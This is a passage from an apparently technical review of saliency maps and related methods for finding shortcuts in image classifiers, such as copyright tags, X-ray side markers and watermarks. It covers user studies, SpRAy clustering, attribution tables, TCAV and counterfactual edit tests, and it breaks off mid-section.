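No group's accuracy differed significantly from that of the group without maps. This is weak evidence that maps have no effect, because only 43 people took part, about six in each of seven groups. The published confidence intervals also match a calculation that treats every answer as independent, although a group's 90 answers on the first task came from only six people. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger, and the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

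The oracle map's highlighting always indicated the right answer, but people who saw it during the first task still got about a quarter of the questions wrong. They must often have misread the map or not relied on it.

Participants also described the networks in their own words. In the first task, 41.7% of people with oracle maps mentioned how one network responded to cars, compared with 16.7% of people without maps and 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. In the blurring task, maps seemed to distract people from a simple pattern. Without maps, 83.3% noticed that blurring never made the network detect a bus or train it had missed before, compared with 33.3% with oracle maps and 12.5% with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. One person with Grad-CAM maps wrote that the network "looks for streaks of similar colour that form a pattern". These percentages are also very uncertain, since the group without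 maps had six people and 83.3% is five of them.

### Do higher scores make maps more useful?

Kares and colleagues compared Grad-CAM, LIME and guided backpropagation on about 170 people with degrees in information or communication technology. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants looked at three photographs with maps, estimated how often a ResNet-50 classified images of that class correctly, and predicted which of six more images it would get right.

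Estimates by people with Grad-CAM maps were off by 18.1 percentage points on average, compared with 20.3 for guided backpropagation and 21.3 for LIME. Both differences were statistically significant. People with Grad-CAM maps also made mistakes on 37% of the individual images, which was significantly lower than the roughly 40% for LIME but not significantly different from the rate for guided backpropagation. People trusted the three kinds of map equally and were equally satisfied with them, so their opinions didn't indicate which was the most useful.

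The mathematical measures favoured a different method, guided backpropagation. It did best on four of the seven, including deletion, even though its maps for ordinary photographs had barely changed when researchers replaced a network's weights with random numbers. Kares and colleagues also checked whether people made better estimates for classes whose maps scored better. For guided backpropagation and LIME, better deletion scores went with more accurate estimates. For LIME, however, better insertion scores went with less accurate estimates, although insertion and deletion are both supposed to measure faithfulness.

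For Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, people also did better on classes where more of the map fell inside a box around the object. But a large, clear object is easier to highlight and may also make the network's accuracy easier to guess, so the maps may not be the cause. With only 12 classes, such differences could produce several of these correlations. The study had no group without maps, so it can show that Grad-CAM was better than LIME but not that either was better than no map.

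The deletion result doesn't directly contradict Colin and colleagues, who found no useful relation between deletion scores and people's performance. They compared different methods, while Kares and colleagues compared classes within each method. A score could help people choose the clearer of two Grad-CAM maps without helping them choose between Grad-CAM and LIME.

### Maps or plain examples?

People can often learn what a model does without any maps, by looking at many images and the model's outputs. For example, someone who sees that the model labels every animal in snow "wolf" could suspect that it relies on the snow. A saliency map describes the model's response to an image the person already has, so it may add little to what they learn from inspecting a test set.

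Sixt and colleagues tested how much people can learn this way. They generated pictures of two abstract animals that differed in the position of their legs. The animals' colour and the shape of their blocks also partly predicted which animal was shown. To check what the network had learned, they changed one property at a time. Changing the legs reversed the classification in 41.7% of cases, changing the colour in 7.1%, and changing the shape in 3.9%.

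In the main study, 240 people judged which properties mattered to the network. One group saw only a grid of 50 pictures, sorted into five columns by the network's score. A second group saw concept-based explanations, which highlighted features that the software had found automatically. This group did worse than the group with the grid. A third group saw counterfactuals, generated pictures that showed how an animal would have to change to alter the network's score. This group did about as well as the grid group overall and better on some properties. But people in a smaller study had struggled to find both the colour and the shape bias with the grid.

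Sixt and colleagues didn't test saliency maps, and they designed the animals to be difficult for such maps. Colour and block shape occupy the same pixels, so a map can't separate them. Their study therefore shows that a simple display of examples is a strong competitor to a map, but not that it is always better. They also mention that Twitter's users needed only the outputs of its image-cropping software to discover that it favoured white people over people of colour.

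The husky task in Colin and colleagues is good evidence that maps can add something. Both groups saw photographs with the model's outputs, including many of its mistakes, and the group that also saw Grad-CAM maps did much better on new photographs. But the photographs they learned from weren't sorted by score, and each round added only five. Colin and colleagues didn't try showing a grid of 50, which might have revealed the role of the background without maps.

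The foxes and Nguyen and colleagues' comparison with similar training images both support the case for plain examples. People also need time to learn to read maps, and in the blurring experiment the maps may have distracted them from a pattern that was visible in the outputs. Maps are probably worth adding when they help people more than a well-arranged set of examples does, and researchers should probably include such a set in their experiments.

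### What the successes have in common

Maps helped most when the cue had its own place in the picture, differed visibly between the classes and had an obvious name. Snow has all three properties, so a person who sees the background highlighted in several photographs can infer a rule and apply it to a new photograph without measuring anything. Blur has no obvious outline, and the ears of two similar foxes don't differ in a way most people can describe.

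An experiment with text fits this pattern. Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers with no machine learning background to improve the newsgroup classifier by crossing out highlighted words they thought should be irrelevant. After three rounds, which took just under 11 minutes per chain of workers, the retrained classifiers did much better on the separate collection of web pages. A highlighted word such as "Posting" shows what the feature is as well as where it is, and people can recognise the same word in any other post. A highlighted patch of fur gives them much less information about what to look for in the next photograph.

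It also helps if people already suspect the right cue. Nearly half of the students in the original husky study had mentioned snow or the background before they saw an explanation, so the maps mainly strengthened a guess they already had. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that users can use explanations to confirm that a model relies on a visible shortcut if they already know which shortcut to look for. That helps an engineer check a suspicion, but not one who has never thought of the scanner or the hospital tag.

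The successful experiments also tended to use simpler models. The wolf classifier relied on one dominant cue, while an ImageNet network that confuses two kinds of fox may combine many. These differences occur together in the experiments, so nobody can say how much each contributes. People studying an unfamiliar model can't tell from the quality of its maps whether the maps will help them, because Colin and colleagues found the fox maps about as faithful and simple as the husky maps that had helped people.

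## Can maps from a whole dataset be combined into rules?

A saliency map can be made for every image in a dataset, but few people will look through ten thousand of them. Researchers have tried to condense such collections by picking a few representative maps, grouping similar maps, or averaging the attributions of named parts of the picture. All three approaches can reveal a strategy that a model uses in only some images. They don't show which property of a highlighted region mattered, so researchers also look for concepts inside the network.

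### Picking a few representative maps

Ribeiro and colleagues published a selection method called submodular pick alongside LIME in 2016. It starts with a table that has a row for each image and a column for each feature. The entry Wᵢⱼ is the attribution of feature j in the explanation of image i. A feature's overall importance is the square root of its column total, ignoring signs:

Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|)

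The coverage of a set of explanations is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of them. The software picks the explanation with the highest coverage, then keeps adding whichever one raises the coverage most. The resulting set always has at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

For example, nine explanations might all give the horse a weight of 1. Four of them also give a copyright tag a weight of 1, and a fifth gives a hurdle a weight of 1. The importances are 3 for the horse, 2 for the tag and 1 for the hurdle. The software first picks an explanation with the tag, for a coverage of 5, and then the one with the hurdle, because any other would add nothing. These two explanations show all three features, while two random ones would do so only 11% of the time. However, the user can't tell from this pair that the tag is four times as common as the hurdle.

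The columns are hard to define for photographs. The word "Posting" is the same feature in every document, but LIME divides each photograph into its own regions, so no single column represents snow across all the photographs. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest comparing regions by colour or other properties, but they left this to future work and tested the method on text. In one test, simulated users chose between two classifiers that had nearly equal validation accuracy but differed by at least five percentage points on test data. They chose better with submodular pick than with random explanations, especially when they saw only a few explanations. To get the same benefit for photographs, someone has to decide when two highlighted regions count as the same feature, which can't be determined from the maps alone.

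### Grouping similar maps

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) group whole maps, so they don't need to define features. They applied their method, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), to two classifiers for PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 object classes. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that feeds statistics about small image patches into a linear model. Both recognised horses about equally well, with average precision of 81.6% and 80.5%, so the scores did not show that they worked differently.

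The analysis has five steps:

1. Draw an LRP map for every photograph of a horse.
2. Shrink each map to a 20 by 20 grid by adding up the relevance in each cell.
3. Link each map to the few maps most similar to it.
4. Look for groups with many links inside them and few links to other maps.
5. Show the groups to a person, who works out what each has in common.

Step 4 uses a matrix L = D − W. The entry wᵢⱼ of W is 1 if maps i and j are linked and 0 if they aren't, and D is a diagonal matrix containing each map's number of links. An eigenvalue of L is a number λ for which Lv = λv for some nonzero vector v. L has as many eigenvalues equal to 0 as there are completely separate groups of maps.

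Six maps that form two separate triangles give the eigenvalues 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. If a single link joins the triangles, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one is exactly 0, but the large gap between the second and third still suggests two groups. Groups in real data are rarely completely separate, so Lapuschkin and colleagues look for such gaps, using a rescaled version of L.

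For the Fisher vector classifier, they found four groups of horse maps. One group marked the horse and rider, and another marked hurdles and similar surroundings. The other two marked a copyright tag, one in portrait-format photographs and the other in landscape-format ones. About a fifth of the horse photographs in both the training and test sets had such a tag, and no one had noticed the tags in years of using the dataset as a benchmark. The neural network's maps formed a single group.

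Lapuschkin and colleagues then checked the finding by editing photographs. When they removed the tag from a picture of a horse, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the neural network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse.

These are two of the four photographs that separated the rules for the eight invented horses. The edited pictures exclude "the tag and a horse shape", because the model classified a car with the tag as a horse. They also exclude "the tag or a horse shape", because the model didn't classify a horse without the tag as a horse. They don't show whether other text would have had the same effect as the tag.

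The Fisher vector classifier also found a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones across the test set. This comparison covers many more photographs than the edits do, but the tagged photographs came from a single online collection and could have differed from the untagged ones in other ways.

The horse example is only modest evidence that clustering is useful, because the researchers had already found the tag by inspecting individual maps. By the earlier sampling calculation, 14 random maps would have a 95% chance of including at least one that shows a strategy the model uses in a fifth of images.

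The aeroplanes are better evidence because SpRAy found a group of maps, bright along the top and bottom, that researchers had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. The neural network needed square inputs, so the software had extended each photograph by repeating its border pixels. This often left smooth blue strips above and below aeroplanes in a clear sky.

To test this, Lapuschkin and colleagues changed the strips. Random noise lowered the aeroplane score most, and sky blue lowered it less than a random colour did. On photographs without aeroplanes, plain strips of a suitable colour raised the score. These edits support a more specific rule than the maps could, because they show that both the smoothness and colour of the strips mattered. The network still relied mainly on the aeroplanes.

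SpRAy compares maps cell by cell, so position matters more than content. If two maps each have a relevance of 1 in one cell and 0 elsewhere, the distance between them is √2 when one has its 1 in the bottom left and the other in the top right, even if both cells contain the same tag. The distance is 0 when both have their 1 in the bottom left, even if one image has a tag there and the other has snow.

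The horse tag had already split into two groups because the photographs had different shapes. In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) expect a watermark whose position varies between pictures to split into a separate group for each position. A person could easily dismiss these small groups as noise.

### Averaging attribution over ink

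Position matters less if someone marks in advance which pixels belong together. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Global Saliency*, did this for classifiers trained on photographs of skin lesions, many of which showed ink that doctors had used to mark a biopsy site. A separate network identified the ink pixels. For each photograph, the researchers then calculated the mean attribution on ink:

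m = (1/|A|) × Σ attribution of each pixel in A

A is the set of ink pixels, and |A| is the number of pixels in that set. Averaging m over the validation set gives what they call global saliency.

Pfau and colleagues also measured how accuracy changed as they included photographs with more attribution on ink. Accuracy rose for melanoma and seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, and fell for the other classes. We would expect this if the classifier treated ink as evidence for those two diagnoses. Yet in the main version of the training data, ink was less common in those two classes (58% of photographs in each) than in four of the other five (66% to 76%). The researchers suggest that the classifier confused ink with dark pigment, but they didn't test this.

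They then trained a classifier on data with the same share of inked photographs in every class. The between-class variance in attribution on ink fell from 0.007 to 0.003, but the drop was not statistically significant. They concede that the bias might have remained without showing up in the maps.

Blanking out everything except the ink gave a clearer result. The original classifier's output stayed the same for 52% of photographs, while the output of the classifier trained on balanced data changed to "Other" for 79%.

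Averaging attributions across images makes sense only if they are on a comparable scale. Completeness helps, because it ties the total attribution to the output. But two of the classifiers had different distributions of attribution despite similar distributions of confidence, so Pfau and colleagues recommend normalising each model's values separately. Another option is to calculate what share of the most highly rated pixels in each photograph, say the top 5%, are ink. Rescaling a map doesn't affect this share. The two ways of pooling gave similar results for Grad-CAM but not for the other saliency method the researchers tried.

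*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) uses a similar average to compare Grad-CAM values for hair, face, body and background in a model that labels people's activities and emotions. Such comparisons are useful because a single average means little by itself. Hinns and Martens point out that a value of 15 on ink is informative only when compared with the value for the lesion or for another model.

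### Segment Attribution Tables

Hinns and Martens extend the idea from one region to many. A segmentation model outlines and names parts of each photograph, such as "eyes" or "mane", and a Segment Attribution Table (SAT) lists the mean attribution of each part:

āᵢ = (1/Zᵢ) × Σ Mᵢ(x, y) × A(x, y)

A(x, y) is the attribution of the pixel at (x, y). Mᵢ(x, y) is 1 if that pixel belongs to segment i and 0 otherwise, and Zᵢ is the number of pixels in segment i. If a method produces negative attributions, the table uses the absolute value of āᵢ.

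Because the absolute value is taken after averaging, positive and negative attributions can cancel. Four pixels with attributions of 3, 3, −3 and −3 average 0, even though each has a large effect. Hinns and Martens intend this, since it puts segments with mixed signs lower in the table. But a segment can have mixed signs for a good reason, as with the eye lesions with positive edges and negative interiors.

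The mean also favours small segments. In the watermark example below, the watermark averages 0.0135 per pixel and the mane 0.0051. If the watermark had 100 pixels and the mane 1,000, their total attributions would be 1.35 and 5.1, so the mane would contribute more but rank lower. The tables record each segment's size and total attribution, so a reader can check whether size affected the ranking.

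Hinns and Martens combine the tables for different images in two ways. Relative aggregation averages a segment only over the images where the software found it. Absolute aggregation counts it as 0 wherever the software didn't find it. The choice can reverse the order, as it would if the watermark appeared in 20 of 100 images and the mane in all of them:

| Segment | Images with the segment | Relative average | Absolute average |
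|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 20 | 0.0135 | 0.0027 |
| Mane | 100 | 0.0051 | 0.0051 |

The relative average is better at revealing a strong but rare cue, while the absolute average better reflects a segment's importance across the whole collection. But software misses some segments that are present, which lowers their absolute averages.

The watermark example comes from networks that Hinns and Martens trained to distinguish horses from zebras. They put watermarks in random corners of some zebra photographs, which would have been a problem for SpRAy. Their combined table shows relative averages of 0.0135 for the watermark, 0.0051 for the mane and 0.0013 for the hooves.

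They also varied the share of zebra training images that had a watermark. The watermark stood out in the tables once the share reached about 15%. At 25%, accuracy was only 3.6 percentage points higher on watermarked test images than on clean ones. They conclude that the tables can reveal a shortcut that has little effect on accuracy.

That is true of the accuracy test they used, but the test wasn't demanding. It added watermarks only to images of zebras, so relying on the watermark gave the correct answer. A network that already recognised most zebras had little room to improve. Testing on watermarked images of horses might have exposed the shortcut earlier.

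The table also had a row for the watermark only because the researchers had put "watermark" on the segmentation model's list of 12 names, in place of "neck". Someone who didn't suspect a watermark might not have listed it. The segmentation model can supply the names itself, but then the result depends on what it happens to detect.

Hinns and Martens tested a less artificial shortcut with the Biased Action Recognition dataset, whose training photographs show each action in a typical setting, such as climbing on a rock wall or diving underwater. They trained one network on these photographs alone. For a second network, they added photographs with other settings and cropped and flipped the images to vary them.

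The person was the most influential segment in only one of six cases (three actions for each of two networks), fewer than we might expect. The person was more important in the second network for all three actions, and segments such as rock and water were generally less important. The change is in the expected direction, but the tables don't show what either network would do if someone replaced the rock wall.

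The list of part names also affects how convincing a table looks. For Chihuahuas, Hinns and Martens asked ChatGPT for characteristic parts and edited its list. The most important parts were then largely the same across six saliency methods, with the eyes ranked first. The researchers warn that some of this agreement may be an artefact, because absolute aggregation ranks every undetected segment last with every saliency method.

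Pooling can't correct an error that all the maps share. If each map has an independent random error of 10 units, the average of 100 maps has a typical error of 1 unit. But if a method always highlights sharp edges, the average highlights them just as much. A table of maps from the edge detector would probably also rank a husky's eyes highly, even though the edge detector doesn't use a classifier.

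### Testing for a concept with TCAV

A table can say that the eyes mattered but not whether their colour or shape did. TCAV, the method from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tests for a property directly. For stripes in a zebra classifier, it works as follows:

1. Collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one of its layers.
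3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector v.
4. For each photograph of a zebra, calculate how the zebra score changes with a small step in that direction: sensitivity = (gradient of the score with respect to the activations) · v.
5. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive sensitivity.

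Suppose a layer has two activations and v is (0.6, 0.8). A photograph with a gradient of (2, −1) has a sensitivity of 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, which is positive. If 80 of 100 zebra photographs have positive sensitivities, the score is 0.8. The score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, so a sensitivity of 0.001 counts as much as a sensitivity of 10.

The striped photographs don't have to show zebras or come from the training data. A concept also doesn't have to be in a particular part of the image, so an analyst can test for blur or brightness, which saliency maps handle badly.

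Even a random set of photographs produces a vector. TCAV therefore repeats the procedure with different random photographs, typically 500 times, and checks that the scores differ consistently from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a version that compares the scores with those of random concepts. This version doesn't have to assume that random concepts score 0.5, though their scores are often close to it.

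In TCAV tests on two ImageNet networks, red was relevant to fire engines and stripes to zebras. The concept "female" was highly relevant to aprons, which suggests a bias that a saliency map highlighting the apron would not have revealed. In the caption experiment, where people did little better than chance with saliency maps, TCAV scores closely followed the networks' accuracy on photographs without captions.

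TCAV also helped with a classifier that grades diabetic eye disease. The classifier often graded mild cases too severely, and a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade had a relatively high TCAV score for mild disease. The doctor who saw the results wanted the model to give that sign less weight.

But the score still depends on gradients, so it has some of the same limits. The two invented horse networks had identical gradient maps. If the concept vectors line up with the networks' internal scores for the tag and the horse, both networks also get a TCAV score of 1 for the tag and 0 for the horse. TCAV therefore can't show that one network needs the horse and the other can do without the tag.

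A concept's name may also misdescribe its vector. As a check, the researchers sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the vector for "CEO", and the three closest were pinstripes. The linear classifier had apparently learned something about suits from the photographs of chief executives, so a class might score high for "CEO" because of clothing. Similarly, if a set of striped photographs mostly shows animals outdoors, the resulting vector could partly represent grass.

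TCAV tests only the concepts an analyst thinks of, which is its biggest limitation for finding unknown shortcuts. For example, few people would have collected examples of smooth blue strips before SpRAy found them.

### Finding concepts automatically

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) can draw a separate map for each channel (learned feature) in a layer of the network. It runs LRP backwards from the class score to that layer, keeps the relevance of one channel, sets the rest to zero and continues to the pixels. A person then looks at images in which the channel was especially relevant and tries to work out what it responds to. Two channels may mark the same ear, one responding to its shape and the other to its fur.

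But a concept may be spread over several channels, so CRAFT looks for recurring combinations of channels. It cuts many small crops from images of one class, records their activations, and finds a few patterns that can be added in different amounts to approximate each crop's activations. For example, the activations (5, 2, 1) are two units of the pattern (2, 1, 0) plus one unit of (1, 0, 1). CRAFT then varies the amount of each pattern to estimate its effect on the output, and maps where the pattern occurs. If a pattern is too broad, CRAFT can repeat the search in an earlier layer.

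The analyst no longer has to think of the concepts in advance but still has to name them. A pattern whose crops all show grey fur could stand for the colour, the texture or huskies in general. The patterns may also be unstable. Asking for ten instead of five may split "fur" into "fur" and "ears", and the calculation can't determine which division is right. Hinns and Martens cite research that found concept methods fragile, and other work in which the concepts didn't match human intuition.

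*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses a second model, which handles both images and text, for part of this work. This model turns example data for each neuron into a vector that represents the neuron's meaning. Analysts can then search the network for a concept such as "watermark", or compare the concepts of two networks, without inspecting every neuron. The system also links neurons to the training data and to predictions.

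Checking for a suspected shortcut this way takes much less work, but each neuron gets only one vector. If a neuron responds to two different cues, as the merged woodpecker feature did, its vector might match neither description well. The search also depends on whether the second model represents the subject well, which is less certain for tissue samples than for dogs.

### Adding words to the maps

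*TextCAM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds words to Grad-CAM and related maps. For each channel of the network, it collects the images that produce the strongest and weakest responses, then uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to help find what distinguishes the two sets. It combines these descriptions, giving more weight to channels that contribute more to the map, and chooses a few matching words from a fixed vocabulary.

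A test of TextCAM used computer-generated scenes with a red or blue object that was either a cube or a ball. Two classifiers shared the same underlying network, but one identified the object's shape and the other its colour. Their Grad-CAM maps were nearly identical in the examples, since both classifiers used the same object. TextCAM's first word was the correct shape for the shape classifier and the correct colour for the colour classifier in all 100 test images.

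This is direct evidence that words can supply information that a map leaves out. But it is an easy case, because the vocabulary had only six words, including all four correct answers. ChatGPT helped produce a much broader vocabulary for ImageNet, but the true reasons for the network's outputs on ImageNet are unknown, so plausible words are weaker evidence there.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a shape classifier on scenes where 90% of the objects of each shape had the same colour. Turning off 175 of its 2,048 channels raised accuracy from 75.7% to 84.3% on test images with balanced colours. The Grad-CAM maps stayed much the same, while TextCAM's words shifted from colours to shapes. But the researchers had chosen the channels using a separate classifier trained to recognise colour, so the experiment doesn't show that TextCAM's words would have been enough to find them.

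Large language models can turn such results into paragraphs. *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (2026) does this for a brain tumour classifier:

1. Draw a map with Grad-CAM or one of two related methods.
2. Keep the brightest part as an outline of the tumour.
3. Look up the outlined area in an atlas of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, to get the names of the regions.
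4. Give the names and other findings to three language models, which each write a report.

Grok 3 did best on coherence and variety of vocabulary, and LLaMA did best on readability. These measures assess the writing, so a report based on a wrong map could score just as well. Region names also don't show which property of the scan the classifier used.

Step 2 carries a further risk because it assumes that the highlighted area is the tumour. This assumption would be wrong for the classifier that labelled a brain scan correctly by using the eyeball. An atlas of the cortex doesn't label the eyeball, so the language model would have to write its report from whatever cortical regions the outline touched, or from none.

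## How can a rule suggested by maps be tested?

Lapuschkin and colleagues tested their horse classifier by erasing a copyright tag from one photograph and pasting it into another, and they learned more from this than from any map. The same kind of experiment can test any rule that predicts outputs.

### Writing a rule that can fail

For the rule about wolves and snow, the procedure would be:

1. Write the rule so that it predicts an output, here "wolf" if there is snow behind the animal and "husky" if there isn't.
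2. List rival rules that fit the same maps, such as "any pale background" or "snow and a wolf-like animal".
3. Find or make images on which the rules disagree, such as huskies on pale sand.
4. Change one property at a time and leave the rest of the image alone.
5. Count how often the output does what the rule says, and compare this with edits that should make no difference.
6. Repeat the count on images that played no part in forming the rule.

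The tester should also decide in advance which result would refute the rule. Suppose the claim is that the rule is right 90% of the time, and the test uses 100 new images. If the claim is true, the rule will get 83 or fewer right only about 2% of the time, so the tester can commit to rejecting the claim if that happens. The rule should predict "wolf" for about half of the images. Otherwise a useless rule could score well, just as answering "yes" every time would have beaten the participants who predicted cats and horses.

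Here is an invented result for 100 photographs of huskies on grass, all of which the model originally labelled "husky":

| New background | Photographs that change to "wolf" |
|---|---|
| Snow | 88 |
| Pale sand | 84 |
| Different grass | 5 |

The snow rule predicts that sand will change nothing, so this result refutes it and favours the rule "any pale background". The different grass is a control, which shows that pasting in a background has little effect by itself. Someone who had tried only snow would have counted 88 successes as evidence for the wrong rule.

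The test has to both add the feature and remove it. Adding snow to pictures of huskies shows whether snow is enough to make the model answer "wolf", and removing it from pictures of wolves shows whether the model needs snow to give that answer. The two invented horse networks differed in whether they needed the tag.

The procedure needs only images and outputs, so it also works for a vision-language model. The tester has to keep the wording of the question fixed and decide beforehand which replies count as "wolf". Replies to the same image may vary, so the tester should also ask about each unedited image several times.

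### Claims about game-playing agents

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, counted how often researchers test what they infer from saliency maps of agents that learn to play Atari games. Each agent is a program that receives the screen image and chooses the next move. From a pool of 90 papers, Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims that relied on saliency maps, all from 11 of the papers. In every claim, researchers took the bright regions to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. Only 3 of the 46 claims came with any further experiment.

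In one of those experiments, maps of a Pac-Man agent suggested that it had memorised positions, so the researchers added a pellet next to a path it had followed in training. The agent ignored the pellet and repeated its old moves. Other claims are almost impossible to disprove. For example, Atrey and colleagues couldn't see how anyone would refute the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. They recommend specifying in each claim which objects the map highlights, what the agent has learned about them and what it does as a result.

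They then tested three such claims, which they had formed by watching agents play with saliency maps overlaid on the screen. They used ToyBox, a version of the games in which a researcher can move an enemy or a wall and the game redraws the picture.

The first claim concerned Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. Maps often light up around a gap, or tunnel, in the wall, and a popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues reasoned that, if so, the bright region should follow the tunnel when they moved the wall sideways. Instead it faded when they moved the wall left and grew stronger when they moved it right. Moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the pattern.

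This result is evidence against reading the bright region as a sign of aiming. It doesn't show that the agent fails to aim at tunnels, because the test measured the map after each change and not where the agent hit the ball. A faithful map can also change when the objects move, as in the two-pixel classifier example.

The second claim was about Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The score displayed on the screen was often as bright in the maps as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used the score as a guide to its route. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways and averaged the results over 50 samples:

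- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 time steps.
- They replaced it with a random number at similar intervals.
- They fixed it for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

This time they also measured the points the agent earned. All four changes hurt its play to different degrees, usually because it died early. Yet the score's brightness in the maps followed nearly the same course as it had without the changes. The maps correctly indicated that the score mattered, but they gave almost no indication of what would happen when it changed. The claim about the route remains uncertain, since an agent might also play badly because it had never seen a score of 3,000 at the start of a game.

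The third claim was that the agent watches for nearby enemies in Amidar, because close enemies seemed brighter in the maps. In maps made by blurring parts of the screen, brightness was weakly correlated with distance, at between −0.19 and −0.32 for the five enemies. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies themselves, the correlations had no consistent direction, ranging from −0.13 to 0.13. Something else that varied with distance during normal play may have produced the original pattern. Here too, they measured the maps and not whether the agent avoided the enemies.

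Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are a tool for exploring rather than explaining. Their experiments covered two games, and only the experiment that altered the scores tested behaviour directly. But the other 43 published claims are hard to defend, because nobody had tried to refute them.

### COVID-19 and the letters on an X-ray

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, combined several kinds of evidence about classifiers that detect COVID-19 in X-rays. They trained convolutional networks the way other teams had, with negative X-rays from one American hospital and positive ones from scientific publications and websites. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis. The figures here come from their preprint, and they published a journal version in 2021.

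They first tested the networks on X-rays from other hospitals, in the Valencia region of Spain, and about half of the predictive performance disappeared. Simpler networks did no better. Nor did it help to count an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. These results made shortcuts the most likely explanation, but didn't show what the shortcuts were.

DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps to find candidate rules to test. They made the maps with a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, drawn from negative training images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, as well as arrows, the edges of the image and the diaphragm.

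Generated images then showed how these regions differed between positive and negative X-rays. The researchers trained one network to make negative X-rays look positive and another to do the reverse, and required that applying both restore the original. The networks changed how dark the lungs were, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also added or removed side markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The classifiers reliably gave the altered images the opposite label.

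However, a generator learns what separates two sets of images, whether or not a particular classifier uses it. It also changes many things in an image at once, so the classifier's new label doesn't show which change mattered.

To isolate one feature, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 in the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million in the negative one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. No patch swap had a larger effect than the marker swap in the positive image, and about four did in the negative one.

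They ran a similar test on the shoulders, which tended to sit at the top of positive X-rays and slightly lower in negative ones. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray up to the top corners multiplied the odds by about 700, again far more than most random patches did. This supports a rule about position.

These odds come from individual X-rays, so they show that the markers and shoulders can have a large effect, but not how often they determine the label. The random patches contained mostly anatomy, so comparing against them can't show whether the network recognised that hospital's marker or reacted to any bright text. Pasting in a marker with a different letter or typeface would test this.

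Good accuracy at the other hospitals would not by itself have shown that the networks weren't using shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front to back or back to front, about as well at new hospitals as at the old ones. If either is related to the diagnosis at both the old and new hospitals, a network can use it as a shortcut and keep its accuracy.

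Sharpness and contrast are hard to test by swapping patches because they are properties of the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a test of the data instead, using "shortcut detectives", networks designed to detect a particular kind of shortcut. If a detective can separate positive from negative X-rays, that shortcut is available in the data. The detectives detected sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. To find out whether a given classifier uses an available shortcut, someone would still have to blur or sharpen X-rays and check how its output changes.

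### Querying the model many times

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that attributions can do no better than guessing in the worst case, then describe a direct alternative. For example, to test whether changing a few pixels of a watermark by up to 5% can raise a score by at least 0.01, their procedure makes random changes within that range, runs the model on each altered image, and reports an effect if the score ever rises.

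It never gives a false alarm, because a score that can't rise in that range won't do so in any of the queries. It can miss an effect that occurs only for a narrow set of changes. To calculate that risk, the tester needs a limit L on how fast the score can change. If the score is up by ε at some point, it must still be above its original value for a distance of ε/L in every direction. With p pixels and a largest change of δ, the chance of finding the effect in n queries is:

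1 − (1 − (2ε / Lδ)ᵖ)ⁿ

If ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, each query for one pixel has a 40% chance of success, and five queries give a 92% chance of at least one success. For ten pixels, each query has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a 90% chance of success then requires roughly 20,000 queries, and the formula gives about 22,000. For 20 pixels, it gives more than 200 million.

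Even these numbers are too low for the worst case. If the score peaks where every pixel has changed by the full 5%, half of the successful range for each pixel lies outside the permitted changes. With ten pixels, this reduces each query's chance of success by a factor of 1,024, so the tester needs about 22 million queries.

The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no method based only on queries can avoid this without knowing more about the model. The limit L is also usually unknown for a deep network. Without it, a search can still prove that an effect exists by finding one, but it can't guarantee that there is none.

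A narrower question takes far fewer queries to answer. Testing the effect of erasing the whole watermark takes one query per image, however many pixels the image has. The result applies only to that edit, but that may be the edit that matters for a rule about watermarks.

### Counting the edits that change the class

In a study that preceded their Segment Attribution Tables, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, applied such edits to whole datasets. As in those tables, a segmentation model names the parts of each image. Software then edits one part at a time by blurring it, recolouring it or painting in something new, and counts each edited image that changes class as a counterfactual. The table lists how often each named part produces one:

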